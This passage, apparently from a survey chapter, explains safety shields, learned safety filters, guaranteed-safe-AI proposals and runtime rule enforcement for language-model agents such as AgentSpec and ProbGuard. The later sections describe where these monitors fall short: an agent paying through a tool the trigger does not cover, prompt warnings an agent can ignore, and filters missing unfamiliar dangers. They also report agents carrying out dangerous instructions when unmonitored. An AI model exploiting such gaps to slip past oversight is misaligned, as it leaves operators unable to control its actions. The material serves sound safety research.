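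Under Giacobbe and colleagues' definition, the shield may never intervene. A vehicle that brakes immediately still covers almost 4.4 metres in half a second, so at any shorter distance no path is safe and the shield permits everything. It requires braking only between about 4.4 and 4.6 metres. The vehicle moves a metre between checks, so it will skip this band in roughly three approaches out of four.

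Extending the horizon to 21 steps helps in this example, because the check then covers one step of driving and the full two seconds of braking. But a vehicle at twice the speed needs 41 steps, and with 18 actions to choose from at each step, even 21 steps allow about 2 × 10²⁶ paths. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, note that a long enough horizon would be enough in practice, but that the required length is not known in general. Short horizons can also distort a learning agent's preferences. In a crossroads test in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent preferred a more rewarding but less safe route whenever its shield checked 75 or fewer steps ahead.

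Requiring the last state examined to lie in a safe set fixes this. For the vehicle, this set contains every state in which the gap is at least the stopping distance, the condition Mitsch and colleagues used in their braking proof. After one step of driving and four of braking, the vehicle has travelled 4.6 metres, is still moving at 8 metres per second and needs another 6.4 metres to stop. The check now triggers at 4.6 + 6.4 = 11 metres, which leaves one metre for the next step and ten for braking. The shield still checks only five steps ahead.

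This also removes the limit on how long the guarantee lasts. Suppose the agent has a plan of H safe steps that ends in the safe set. After it takes the first step, H − 1 steps remain. Some action at the end of the plan keeps the agent in the safe set, so adding that action gives a new plan of H safe steps that also ends there. An agent that starts with such a plan will therefore always have another, as long as the world follows the model. Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility* and rely on it in *model predictive control*, where a computer repeatedly plans a short stretch and carries out only the beginning.

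*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) takes its safe set from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Finding a good set is the hard part, because the simple ones are small. For example, the states in which a robot is at rest form a safe set, but every plan must then end with the robot standing still. When planning five steps ahead, the vehicle could go no faster than 2 metres per second. The same kind of limit slowed the car on the racetrack.

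Larger sets usually come from neural networks, which only approximate them, and the argument for recursive feasibility fails if the set is not exactly right. Lunardi and colleagues point out that making the set smaller doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a designer removes all states slower than one metre per second from the vehicle's safe set. The vehicle can still avoid the wall from every remaining state, but it has to slow down near the wall, which takes it out of the set, so the set no longer guarantees a next plan.

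Lunardi and colleagues therefore define broader kinds of safe set, which an agent may leave for a limited number of steps if it can return. Their planners can apply the condition to a state before the last one. One planner moves the condition to an earlier step in each round, as the agent gets closer to the state that satisfied it. Another solves several planning problems in parallel, each with the condition at a different step. In simulations of a six-joint robot arm, these methods broke fewer constraints than existing methods did and followed their targets about as well. The researchers expect the broader sets to be easier to compute and certify, but they have not tested this thoroughly.

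Sometimes a robot cannot compute a safe set in time because it sees only part of its surroundings. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) argues that a guarantee for all future time would need strong assumptions about what the robot has not yet seen, so it uses a finite horizon instead. It compares this to model predictive control without a condition on the last state, which practitioners often use because it works well. A finite horizon may be acceptable for a robot that can always stop within the space it has already seen, but it would bring back the original problem for the vehicle approaching the wall.

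### A model checker on a small robot

A model checker normally runs on a powerful computer and examines a finished design. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler and colleagues ran one on a small wheeled robot to plan its next few moves. The robot has a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer with one gigabyte of memory, and a laser scanner that measures the distance to obstacles all around it.

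An earlier project used a standard model checker, SPIN, to plan overtaking in a driving simulator. According to *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2023), a first version of the robot work, checking the model took about 20 milliseconds, but preparing it took about three seconds. Chandler and colleagues avoid this delay by fixing the structure of the model in advance. It has 15 states, which stand for the positions and headings the robot can reach by turning left or right and driving straight. When the scanner detects an obstacle ahead, the program only has to mark which of these states are free.

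The model checker then tries to prove that there is no safe way out. In temporal logic, the claim is

¬(safe U (safe ∧ horizon)),

where U means "until" and "horizon" marks states from which the way ahead looks clear. If the claim is false, the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of safe states that ends with a clear way ahead. The robot uses this sequence as its plan. For example, it might turn left, drive to the next wall, turn left again and continue straight on. The program tries shorter plans first.

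Chandler and colleagues compared this robot with one that reacted to a single obstacle at a time. Over 45 runs each in a cul-de-sac, the simple robot had three collisions and the planning robot had none. They also let each robot roam a larger enclosure twice for five minutes. The simple robot collided six times in total and once spent 89 seconds trapped in the cul-de-sac, while the planning robot had no collisions.

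Each plan took between 2.5 and 21.6 milliseconds to compute, well within the deadline of 100 milliseconds. These are measured times rather than a proved worst case, but a bound should be fairly easy to derive for such a small model. The scanner is slower than the planner, delivering about five scans a second, so an obstacle can go unnoticed for 200 milliseconds before planning begins.

The paper also gives two proofs, which Chandler and colleagues call informal. One shows that the robot cannot get stuck in a corner by alternating between left and right turns. The other shows that no obstacle enters a safety zone around the robot while it drives straight. To keep the zone clear, the robot monitors a strip in front of it and turns or stops when something appears there. This proof assumes that nothing else moves and that the robot does not drift sideways between scans, although pilot tests had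 shown that it veered strongly to the right.

The second proof also conflicts with the printed definition of the strip. The proof requires the strip to extend beyond the edge of the safety zone by the distance the robot covers between scans, but the definition measures that distance from the robot's centre, which makes the strip too short. This is probably a slip in the formula and is easy to correct, but a proof checker such as KeYmaera X would not have accepted the step.

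## Bounded safety with learned world models, from 2021

Chandler and colleagues' robot planned with a hand-made model of 15 states, and the bounded-prescience shield could try out moves on the games' own emulator. Few agents have such a model or an emulator. For example, nobody can write down how sweets tumble out of an open bag when a robot arm lifts it, and a kitchen has no emulator. Since 2021, several groups have let agents learn a world model from recorded experience and checked safety inside that model. A neural network's predictions replace a designer's description of the world, so any guarantee has to allow for how wrong those predictions may be.

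### Latent shielding

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced this approach as *latent shielding*. The method builds on Dreamer, a learning agent with a world model made of neural networks. The model compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action changes those numbers. In one test, it reduced an image of 12,288 numbers to 230. Latent shielding adds a network that learns from labelled experience which latent states break a domain rule.

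Before each action, the shield uses the model to predict up to 20 "imagined" futures. Each begins with the proposed action and then follows the agent's own policy, with a little random variation. If the share of futures with a breach exceeds a threshold, such as 15%, the shield looks for another action with a safe future. If it finds none, it picks an action at random. This shield concentrates on the paths the agent is likely to take, whereas the bounded-prescience shield may have to search every path.

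A learned shield can hinder its own training. An untrained network may label every state unsafe, and the shield would then keep the agent from gathering the experience needed to correct those labels. He et al. therefore left the shield off for the first 10 episodes in one test and the first 60 in another. In the test where they compared delayed and immediate shielding, agents with the delay earned more reward over their first 100 episodes.

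The first test was a grid world with forbidden squares, which either stayed the same or changed from one episode to the next. In the second, a car had to drive up to the edge of a cliff without going over, while its controls sometimes stuck for a step. These are averages over five trained agents:

| Test | Shield | Breaches per test episode | Breaches during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | none | 2.25 | 2,306 |
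| | latent | 0.30 | 1,262 |
| | bounded prescience | 0 | 0 |
| Changing grid | none | 33.7 | 15,309 |
| | latent | 4.50 | 14,018 |
| | bounded prescience | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | none | 0.54 | 158 |
| | latent | 0.18 | 92 |
| | bounded prescience | 0.22 | 80 |

In the grid worlds, the latent shield cut the number of breaches after training by a factor of at least seven. The bounded-prescience shield prevented all breaches because it had the exact simulator. On the cliff task, the difference between the two shields is too small to mean much, though the latent shield used at most 20 imagined futures per step and the bounded-prescience shield used 1,024.

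The training results are less encouraging, since the latent shield prevented only 8% of the breaches in the changing grid. He et al. accept this as necessary because an agent without prior knowledge must visit unsafe states to learn which ones they are. They also noticed that the agent with the bounded-prescience shield had a poorer world model, possibly because it never entered an unsafe state and so had no examples to learn from. A learned shield needs records of failure, which for a hospital cart would have to come from a simulator or staged accidents with dummies.

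He and colleagues state that their shield loses the formal guarantee. It is approximately bounded safe with respect to the learned model, and its safety in the real environment depends on how faithful that model is. They leave open whether anyone could build a version with a proof.

### How many futures to imagine

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out part of such a proof. Their shield decides whether a state is ε-bounded safe. (They write Δ for this ε.) The exact probability p that the next n steps are free of failure is too expensive to compute for an Atari game, so the shield estimates it:

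1. The agent's *task policy*, which it has trained to earn reward, proposes an action.
2. The shield imagines m futures that begin with this action and continue with the task policy.
3. It counts the futures without a breach. Their share, p̂, is the estimate of p.
4. If p̂ is at least 1 − ε + e, where e is an allowance for error in the estimate, the agent takes the action. Otherwise a backup policy chooses.

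The number of futures follows from *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result about averages. Treat each future as a draw that counts 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. If the draws are independent and come from the true world model, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2·exp(−2me²).

To be wrong by e or more with probability at most β, it is enough that the right-hand side is no larger than β. Solving for m gives

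m ≥ ln(2/β) / (2e²).

For an error of 0.05 with 99% confidence, β is 0.01 and ln(200) is about 5.30. Dividing by 2 × 0.0025 gives 1,060 futures. This number does not depend on how many states the world has, so the method is usable in worlds with too many states to solve a safety game like the water tank's. The number does grow quickly with the accuracy required. An error of 0.01 takes about 26,500 futures and an error of 0.001 takes 2.6 million, so this kind of sampling suits limits of a few per cent much better than limits of one in a million.

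In the experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli set ε to 0.1, e to 0.09 and m to 512. The agent could therefore take its proposed action only if at least 507 of the 512 futures were safe. The check covered 30 steps, or two seconds of play. A limit of 10% per two seconds is loose, because the risk builds up from one window to the next.

Learned models become less accurate the further ahead they predict, so the shield simulated only 15 steps. To account for danger beyond that, it used *safety critics*, networks trained to estimate how much danger the task policy will run into after a given state. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot near a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. Even if the vat is more than 15 steps away, a trained critic can rate the belt itself as dangerous. Other planners use a safe set for this purpose, but a critic's estimates are not proven correct.

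The backup policy has no proof either. The agent learns it in the same world model by minimising breaches and ignoring reward. Unlike Simplex, the shield checks only what would happen under the task policy, so when it rejects an action, there is no guarantee that the backup can still prevent the failure.

### The error that sampling cannot remove

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between p̂ and p when futures are sampled from the true world model, but the shield samples them from a learned one. Sampling more futures brings p̂ closer to the probability of safety *in the learned model*, which may be far from p.

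Suppose there is a 0.5% chance in each step that somebody comes out of a storeroom right in front of the moving cart. Nobody did so while the cart was collecting data, so the learned model gives this event a probability of zero. The imagined futures then contain no collisions, whether the shield samples a thousand of them or a million. The true probability of a collision within 30 steps is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%.

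To bound this error, let α be the largest difference, in any state, between the probabilities that the two models give to any event in the next step. (Statisticians call this the total variation distance.) A single step in the learned model can then go differently from the real one with probability at most α. Over n steps, the chance that it has gone differently at least once is at most nα. With probability at least 1 − β, the total error is therefore

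|p̂ − p| ≤ √(ln(2/β) / 2m) + nα.

Increasing m shrinks the first term but not the second, which only a better model or a shorter horizon can reduce. In the storeroom example, α is 0.005 and n is 30, so the second term is 0.15, just above the actual error of 14 percentage points.

Goodall and Belardinelli divide the permitted error equally between the two terms. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many futures, so the number required rises from 1,060 to 4,239. The condition on the model is much harder to meet. For an error of 0.05 over 30 steps, α must be at most 0.025/30, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

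They also calculate how much experience an agent would need to ensure such accuracy if it learned by counting how often each action leads to each state. With their experimental settings, the formula for a grid world with four moves and four possible next states gives about 14 million trials of each move in each state. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer trials would probably be enough in practice. But an Atari agent that learns from 10 million steps in total falls far short of that figure, and most states in a real corridor would never occur twice.

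Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition on α "quite strong" and suggest that it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety. For agents that see images rather than states, they prove that a standard part of Dreamer's training objective is an upper limit on the model's error about the underlying state. Training lowers this limit, which is a good reason to use such a model, but doesn't ensure that it is low enough in every state. The guarantee therefore still depends on a number that nobody has measured.

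### Results in games and simulated robots

Goodall and Belardinelli used a newer version of Dreamer to train agents on five Atari games for 10 million steps each. The rules included not overheating the gun in Assault and not crashing the car in Enduro.

| Game | Breaches without shield | Breaches with shield | Best score without | Best score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
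| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The reductions range from 21% in Enduro to 97% in KungFuMaster, and no score fell noticeably. Scores rose in some games, probably because breaking the rules there also loses the agent points or lives, and Goodall and Belardinelli warn that safety and reward will not always go together. They trained each agent only once, so some of the differences may be luck. In Enduro, Rainbow, an older learning method with neither a shield nor a world model, had fewer breaches (108,000) than the shielded agent.

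Even the best result leaves more than ten thousand breaches. Most of the shield's parts are useless at the start of training, and the bound on the estimate gives no protection until the model is accurate.

In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) next tested shielding in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals without entering hazardous areas. Positions and motor forces vary continuously there, and the agents observed only camera images. The original shield worked erratically. Goodall and Belardinelli suspected that the task policy kept proposing the shortest route through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking, so the robot made no progress.

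They therefore added a penalty to the task policy's training, so that it also learned to avoid hazards. The comparison here is with an agent that had the same kind of world model and a self-adjusting penalty for breaches, but no shield. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| Task | Reward, penalty only | Reward, shield and penalty | Breaches, penalty only | Breaches, shield and penalty |
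|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 19.2 | 17.3 | 24,996 | 9,354 |
| Point robot, harder course | 15.8 | 10.6 | 52,157 | 29,720 |
| Car, easier course | 11.2 | 8.9 | 28,639 | 11,423 |

The shield prevented 43% to 63% of the breaches, but the robots earned 10% to 33% less reward. The agents were still improving on the harder course when training stopped. In a run ten times as long on the easier course, the simple penalty became unstable, but two that were more complex did not. One scales down the reward for actions from which the backup policy would be less likely to stay safe, and the other gives little weight to reward from imagined futures that contain a breach.

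The settings for these runs list a 1% chance that the estimate is off by more than 0.09. The formula for a learned model requires 1,309 futures for that, but the shield used 512, which gives a confidence of only about 75%. More computing can easily correct this, but it can't easily satisfy the condition on the model, which requires α to be at most 0.0015 at these settings.

### Reachability in learned representations

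Goodall and Belardinelli's shield predicts what the task policy would do next. Another group of methods checks whether *any* policy could still avoid failure, as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this calculation to latent states. It targets failures that a person recognises at once but can't write as a formula, such as coffee overflowing. For example, if a robot arm has pulled up the bottom of an open bag of sweets too fast, the sweets will spill whatever the arm does next, even though none has fallen yet.

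Their *latent safety filter* has three learned parts. The world model comes from recordings of the robot's camera images and actions, including clumsy and unsafe ones. A classifier, trained on images that people have labelled safe or unsafe, gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure. Finally, a third network approximates the value function

V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and [max over actions of the average V(z′)],

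where z′ is the next latent state according to the world model. The latent state in one experiment had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid. The network learns V from imagined experience instead, which spares the robot further accidents. At run time, the filter switches from the task policy to the action with the highest value once V is no longer positive.

The original game between the controller and the disturbance takes the minimum value over everything the disturbance can do, but this version takes the average. Suppose an action leads to a state with value 1 nine times out of ten, and otherwise to a state with value −2, where failure is certain. The average is 0.7, so the filter permits the action. Nakamura and colleagues mention that one could use the worst of several predictions instead. The world model in their robot-arm experiments makes a single prediction for each action, which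 removes the average but also leaves out chance.

The researchers could compare the learned filter with an exact grid solution for a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. In a harder simulation, an arm worked among objects that it was allowed to push and tilt but not topple. The filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. As a monitor, it reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no missed dangers and no false alarms. In a test with a real arm and an open bag of sweets, the filter corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled them. It still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the bag and the background.

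These are good results for a task that no earlier method could state, but they don't prove safety, and Nakamura and colleagues don't claim they do. They write that even a perfectly computed V would give an assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The robot would try its hardest to avoid failure, but only "in its representation of the world".

Two later papers make such filters more practical. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify what to avoid by showing the filter an image while the robot is running. The filter needs no retraining because its designers treated any image in the training data as a possible failure. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) addresses the abrupt switch between the task policy and the backup, which can spoil a delicate movement. A control barrier function would adjust the action gently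 instead, but the value functions that existing methods learn are unsuitable for this. In tests that included a real robot arm, a corrected training method doubled the task completion rate compared with switching filters.

### Refusing to trust the model

A learned model produces a prediction for any action, including actions unlike anything in its data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show that such predictions can be dangerously wrong, using a simulated car and two forbidden areas. For one of these areas, the training data contained no examples of the car entering. When the car's actions would take it into that area, the model predicted that it would suddenly jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive in.

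Their remedy is to treat ignorance as a kind of failure. They train several networks to make the same prediction and measure how much the networks disagree. Where the data are plentiful, the networks should agree, even about how random the outcome is. Disagreement, u, therefore indicates a lack of knowledge rather than ordinary noise. The margin becomes

the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ·(threshold − u),

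where κ is a positive constant. It is negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The value function then takes care of both dangers at once, so the filter steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it gets into them. Seo and colleagues tried this with a robot arm that played Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower. Most of the ways the tower can fall were missing from the data. The filter recognised risky moves by a human operator in advance and replaced them with familiar, safe ones.

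They set the threshold with conformal prediction, the method that other researchers use to correct learned safe sets. The resulting guarantee is

P(u < threshold, given that the transition is familiar) ≥ 1 − a,

where a is a small number that the designer chooses. This limits false alarms. It does not limit the chance that an unfamiliar and dangerous transition slips through, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar transitions to test on. The networks share their training data and may all make the same mistake. If none of them has ever seen a glass door, they may well agree that the way is clear.

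Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, address this weakness, which is that disagreement can stay small while the predictions drift away from what the robot observes. Their filter measures the drift directly by comparing the predicted latent state, after each step, with the one inferred from the new observation. It uses the recent errors to set a region of uncertainty around the current state and takes the lowest value of V within that region. The region is small when the model predicts well, so the filter seldom interferes, but it grows after a run of bad predictions, and the filter then intervenes more readily. In simulations and on hardware, this significantly reduced failures compared with the best earlier latent filters, and the robots still completed their tasks.

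The method guarantees how often the region covers the true error over a finite time. This is more than the earlier filters offered, because the guarantee applies while the robot is running and doesn't require the world to resemble the training data. However, the region can cover the error most of the time and still miss it at the moment that matters, and the value function inside the region is itself only learned. Like a ModelPlex monitor, the filter also detects an error only after the prediction has failed. It can respond to a floor that has become slippery, since the first metre of sliding reveals the change, but a person stepping out of a storeroom causes no earlier prediction error for it to detect.

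### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of far more capable AI systems on the same combination of a model, a rule and a check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches by three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
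- The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

CIRCA's plans and the braking proofs in KeYmaera X already fit this definition for small domains. Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious target, systems that could do harm on a large scale. They argue that testing cannot rule out rare or deliberately concealed failures in such systems. The proof may be probabilistic, for example showing that the chance of a specified harm stays below some limit.

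Each component depends on an assumption. The model must be accurate, or at least represent its uncertainty correctly, in every respect that matters for the harm in question. The specification must cover the harms people care about. The proof must be feasible for a system controlled by a large neural network, which nobody can analyse line by line. A verifier can avoid this last difficulty by checking each output instead of the network, as a shield does.

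### A cautious bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the first assumption. A learner that doesn't know which of many possible world models is true assigns each a prior probability and updates these probabilities as observations come in. An action may be harmless according to the most probable model but disastrous according to another. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a model that is both plausible and pessimistic, and use its estimate of harm.

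The probability that the agent assigns to the true model may fall for a while because of misleading observations, but it is unlikely to fall very far, since the observations come from that model. With probability at least 1 − β, it never drops below β times its prior. So if the agent considers every model whose probability is at least β times its prior, and takes the highest probability of harm that any of them gives, then the true probability of harm is no higher, again with probability at least 1 − β.

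Suppose the cart's learner gives the true model a prior of at least 0.1, and β is 0.01. The floor is 0.001. After a month of observations, it has three models of what happens if the cart takes a certain corner at full speed:

| Model | Current probability | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Staff keep to the right | 90% | 0.1% |
| Staff walk anywhere | 9.95% | 2% |
| Children play behind the corner | 0.05% | 60% |

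The average over the three models is about 0.3%. The third model lies below the floor, so the cautious estimate is 2%, the higher figure of the other two. If the hospital's limit is 1%, a shield that used the average would let the cart take the corner at full speed, while one that used the cautious estimate would make it slow down. If the prior were 0.01, the floor would be 0.0001, so the third model would count and the bound would rise to 60%.

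The example also shows that the bound can make the agent too cautious. With thousands of models, a barely plausible one will often predict disaster, so the agent may do nothing. The bound also assumes that the true model is among those under consideration, so in the storeroom example it fails if no model includes the storeroom. It requires the learner to compute the probabilities correctly, which is infeasible for models of realistic size, and Bengio and colleagues list practical approximations among the open problems. Every model must also be able to predict "harm", so somebody has to define it first.

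### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that the approach can address the dangers it is meant for. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as well as the model describes it. Engineers have excellent models of braking distances but nothing comparable for how a person responds to persuasion, how a new molecule acts in the body or how a society reacts to widespread false news. Harms of these kinds are what worry people most about advanced AI.

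Supporters reply that a model need not be complete, because it can allow for more behavior than will occur. Mitsch and colleagues' robots, for example, allow for people walking in any direction up to a top speed. This works well when a simple limit is enough to guarantee safety. Nobody has proposed a similar limit on how much a message can influence people, and if the model allowed for every possible response, the planner could never send a message.

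Harm is also hard to specify. "No contact while moving" is a clear rule for a cart, but a rule of "no harm to the patient" would have to account for side effects, consent and the harm of withholding treatment. Designers usually specify something narrower, such as limits on voltage or on the concentration of a substance. This is sensible, but the guarantee then covers only the listed harms. Learned specifications, like the classifier for spilled sweets, don't need a formula but reintroduce statistical error.

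A third objection is that even a perfect model needs to know the present state of the world, and Dickson thinks it unrealistic to measure this in the necessary detail. Sensors can be faulty, and an attacker can feed them false data. Supporters would monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simple backup when observations depart from the model. This is the Simplex design again, and it helps as long as a safe backup exists and the monitor detects the departure early enough. Operators of a power station can usually name a safe condition to return to, but the backup is much less clear for an AI system that has already sent out dangerous instructions.

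The objections seem to me to rule out, at least for now, a general guarantee that an AI system will do no harm. They are much weaker where engineers already have good models, can specify the unacceptable outcomes and have a simple fallback. The main programme built on the idea, Safeguarded AI, started with such domains. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, set it up in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as programme director. Its intended uses included balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains. Bengio took a different direction with LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025. It is developing an AI system that would estimate the probability that another system's action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is too high, without pursuing goals of its own.

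## Rules enforced on language-model agents, 2024–2026

Guaranteed safe AI is still a research programme, but businesses already use language-model agents that act through software tools. Such an agent reads a request and calls a program, for example to send an email, delete a file or move money. It then reads the result and chooses its next call. An inappropriate action here is a wrong payment, deletion or message, and is often irreversible.

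Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni took up this problem long before language models, in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). They imagined a software agent with orders to free some disk space, which does so by deleting valuable files that have no backup. They therefore let the user give the planner two kinds of condition besides the goal. Let C be a condition on a file, such as "the file exists or has a backup":

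- *dont-disturb* C: for every file that satisfies C before the plan starts, C stays true throughout.
- *restore* C: for every file that satisfies C before the plan starts, C is true again when the plan ends.

"Restore" is for changes that are harmless if temporary. For example, the agent may unpack a compressed file to search it, provided it compresses the file again. If a file already violated C, neither condition makes the agent responsible for it. Weld and Etzioni kept classical planning's closed-world assumption, and their agent knows exactly what its actions do.

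Weld and Etzioni's planner finished the whole plan before carrying out any of it. A language-model agent usually chooses its calls one at a time, and most recent systems check each call just before it runs. This works for "dont-disturb" but not for "restore", because if a monitor stops the agent after it has unpacked a file, the file stays unpacked.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, who had helped to define safety and liveness in 1985, explained why a monitor that halts a program when its next step would break a rule can enforce only safety properties. The monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far, so it must reject a bad run after finitely many of them. No continuation of those steps may be acceptable, because otherwise the monitor would halt a program that could still have kept the rule. A rule is a safety property if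 every run that breaks it has a finite beginning with no acceptable continuation.

A monitor that can edit a program's actions can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described such monitors, called *edit automata*, in 2005. If a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, an edit automaton can hold each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then release both in order.

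Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that this does not carry over to agents whose actions take effect at once. He studies a *gate*, which allows, blocks or replaces each tool call before it runs. The gate should be *sound*, meaning that no breach ever occurs, and *transparent*, meaning that it never alters the calls of an agent that would have kept the rule. No gate can meet both requirements for the confirmation rule. A gate that allows the payment can't reverse it if the confirmation never follows, and a gate that blocks the payment interferes with an agent that would have sent the confirmation.

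Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is enough to recognise every sequence of calls that has not yet broken it. For example, a gate enforcing the rule "pay no supplier more than €10,000 a day" needs a running total for each supplier and day, plus a clock the agent can't change. The theorem assumes the gate gets correct answers to any question its rules contain, such as whether an email includes patient data.

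In Ray's model, blocking a call has no effect on the outside world, so the agent always has a backup action. Checking only the next call is therefore enough to guarantee safety however long the agent runs. The vehicle moving towards a wall had no such backup, so its shield needed a safe set. Software agents lose this advantage when doing nothing can cause harm. For example, if the rule is to cancel a wrong order before noon, a gate that keeps blocking the agent's attempts to cancel it will cause a breach.

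### AgentSpec: trigger, condition, response

Suppose the hospital has a purchasing assistant, and its domain rule is that it never pays an invoice that staff have not approved. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has three main parts:

| Part | Purchasing rule |
|---|---|
| trigger | the assistant is about to call "pay" |
| check | staff have not approved this invoice |
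| enforce | ask a person before going on |

A change in the surroundings or the end of the task can also trigger a rule. The response can be to ask a person, stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model review its plan and choose again. The last is the weakest of the four because it leaves the decision to the model that proposed the unsafe action.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. A simulated household robot was given dangerous instructions, such as to pour water over a laptop. It carried out up to 79% of them without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with rules. Its success on harmless tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. With rules, a driving system obeyed traffic laws in all eight scenarios in which it had previously broken a traffic law, crashed or got stuck.

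The third agent wrote and ran computer code, and Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec intercepted the risk in over 90% of cases. Their figures by category show that the agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). Another 58 belonged to two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the fault in question, and excluding these raises the share to 91%. The rules caught only 3 of 25 programs that could leak information through a side channel. Wang and colleagues also inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

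AgentSpec's rules add only milliseconds to each decision. The evidence that they prevent harm comes from experiments, though, and Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. A hospital would have to write its rules before knowing what its assistant will try. AgentSpec reliably runs the check whenever the trigger occurs, but whether this enforces the domain rule depends on both the check and the trigger. For example, a rule about payments doesn't run if the assistant pays through a second tool that the trigger doesn't mention.

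### ProbGuard: estimating the risk ahead

Checking an agent's next action can come too late to prevent a violation. In *ProbGuard* (first named Pro2Guard), Wang and Wei (2025) give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the robot is at the front gate after nine minutes and fifty seconds away, it has not yet broken the rule, but it can't get back in time.

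ProbGuard describes each state by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the stove on?", and counts in recorded runs how often one description follows another. The result is a Markov chain rather than a Markov decision process, because the probabilities already include the agent's choices. While the agent works, a model checker computes the probability that the agent will remain safe, given its current state. ProbGuard intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold.

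Suppose the records for the purchasing assistant contain 200 visits to the state "payment form open, invoice not approved". The assistant paid in 28 cases, asked for approval in 100 and closed the form in 72. ProbGuard adds one to each count so that a possible but unobserved step never gets a probability of zero. The estimated chance of an unapproved payment is then 29/203, or about 14%. If the other two steps are safe, the probability of staying safe is about 86%. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard would intervene before the assistant proposed the payment.

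In Wang and Wei's version for language-model agents, the usual intervention is a warning in the agent's prompt, which the agent can ignore. These warnings reduced the household robot's unsafe behaviour by 65%, and it completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the robot instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the robot completed fewer tasks.

Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every breach in seven scenarios. With a threshold that caused no false alarms, the warning came up to 15.8 seconds ahead. In one scenario, however, the average was only 0.01 seconds at the two lower thresholds. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds for driving (under 0.05 for the household robot), so a 0.01-second warning would come too late to be useful.

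The theorem behind ProbGuard concerns the accuracy of the estimate. With enough recorded runs,

P(|estimated probability of safety − true probability| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the designer chooses ε and δ. The number of visits required to each state is proportional to the square of a factor B, which measures how much small errors in single steps can grow over a whole run. In driving, a car mostly stays in the same state from one moment to the next, and B is between 10⁷ and 10⁸. Its square is then at least 10¹⁴. Wang and Wei therefore turn to a weaker guarantee that covers only the one property they monitor and needs far fewer samples. Even so, they trained each driving model on 30 runs, which they acknowledge is well below what a certificate requires. The driving results show that the warnings can be useful, but the theorem doesn't apply to them.

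Even a certified estimate would depend on the questions that define the states. Without the question "Does the invoice come from a new supplier?", for example, the chain averages the risks of new and familiar suppliers.

### Agent-C: the order of calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which handles rules about the order of tool calls. The purchasing rule becomes

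for every call pay(i), there is an earlier call approve(i) that returned "yes",

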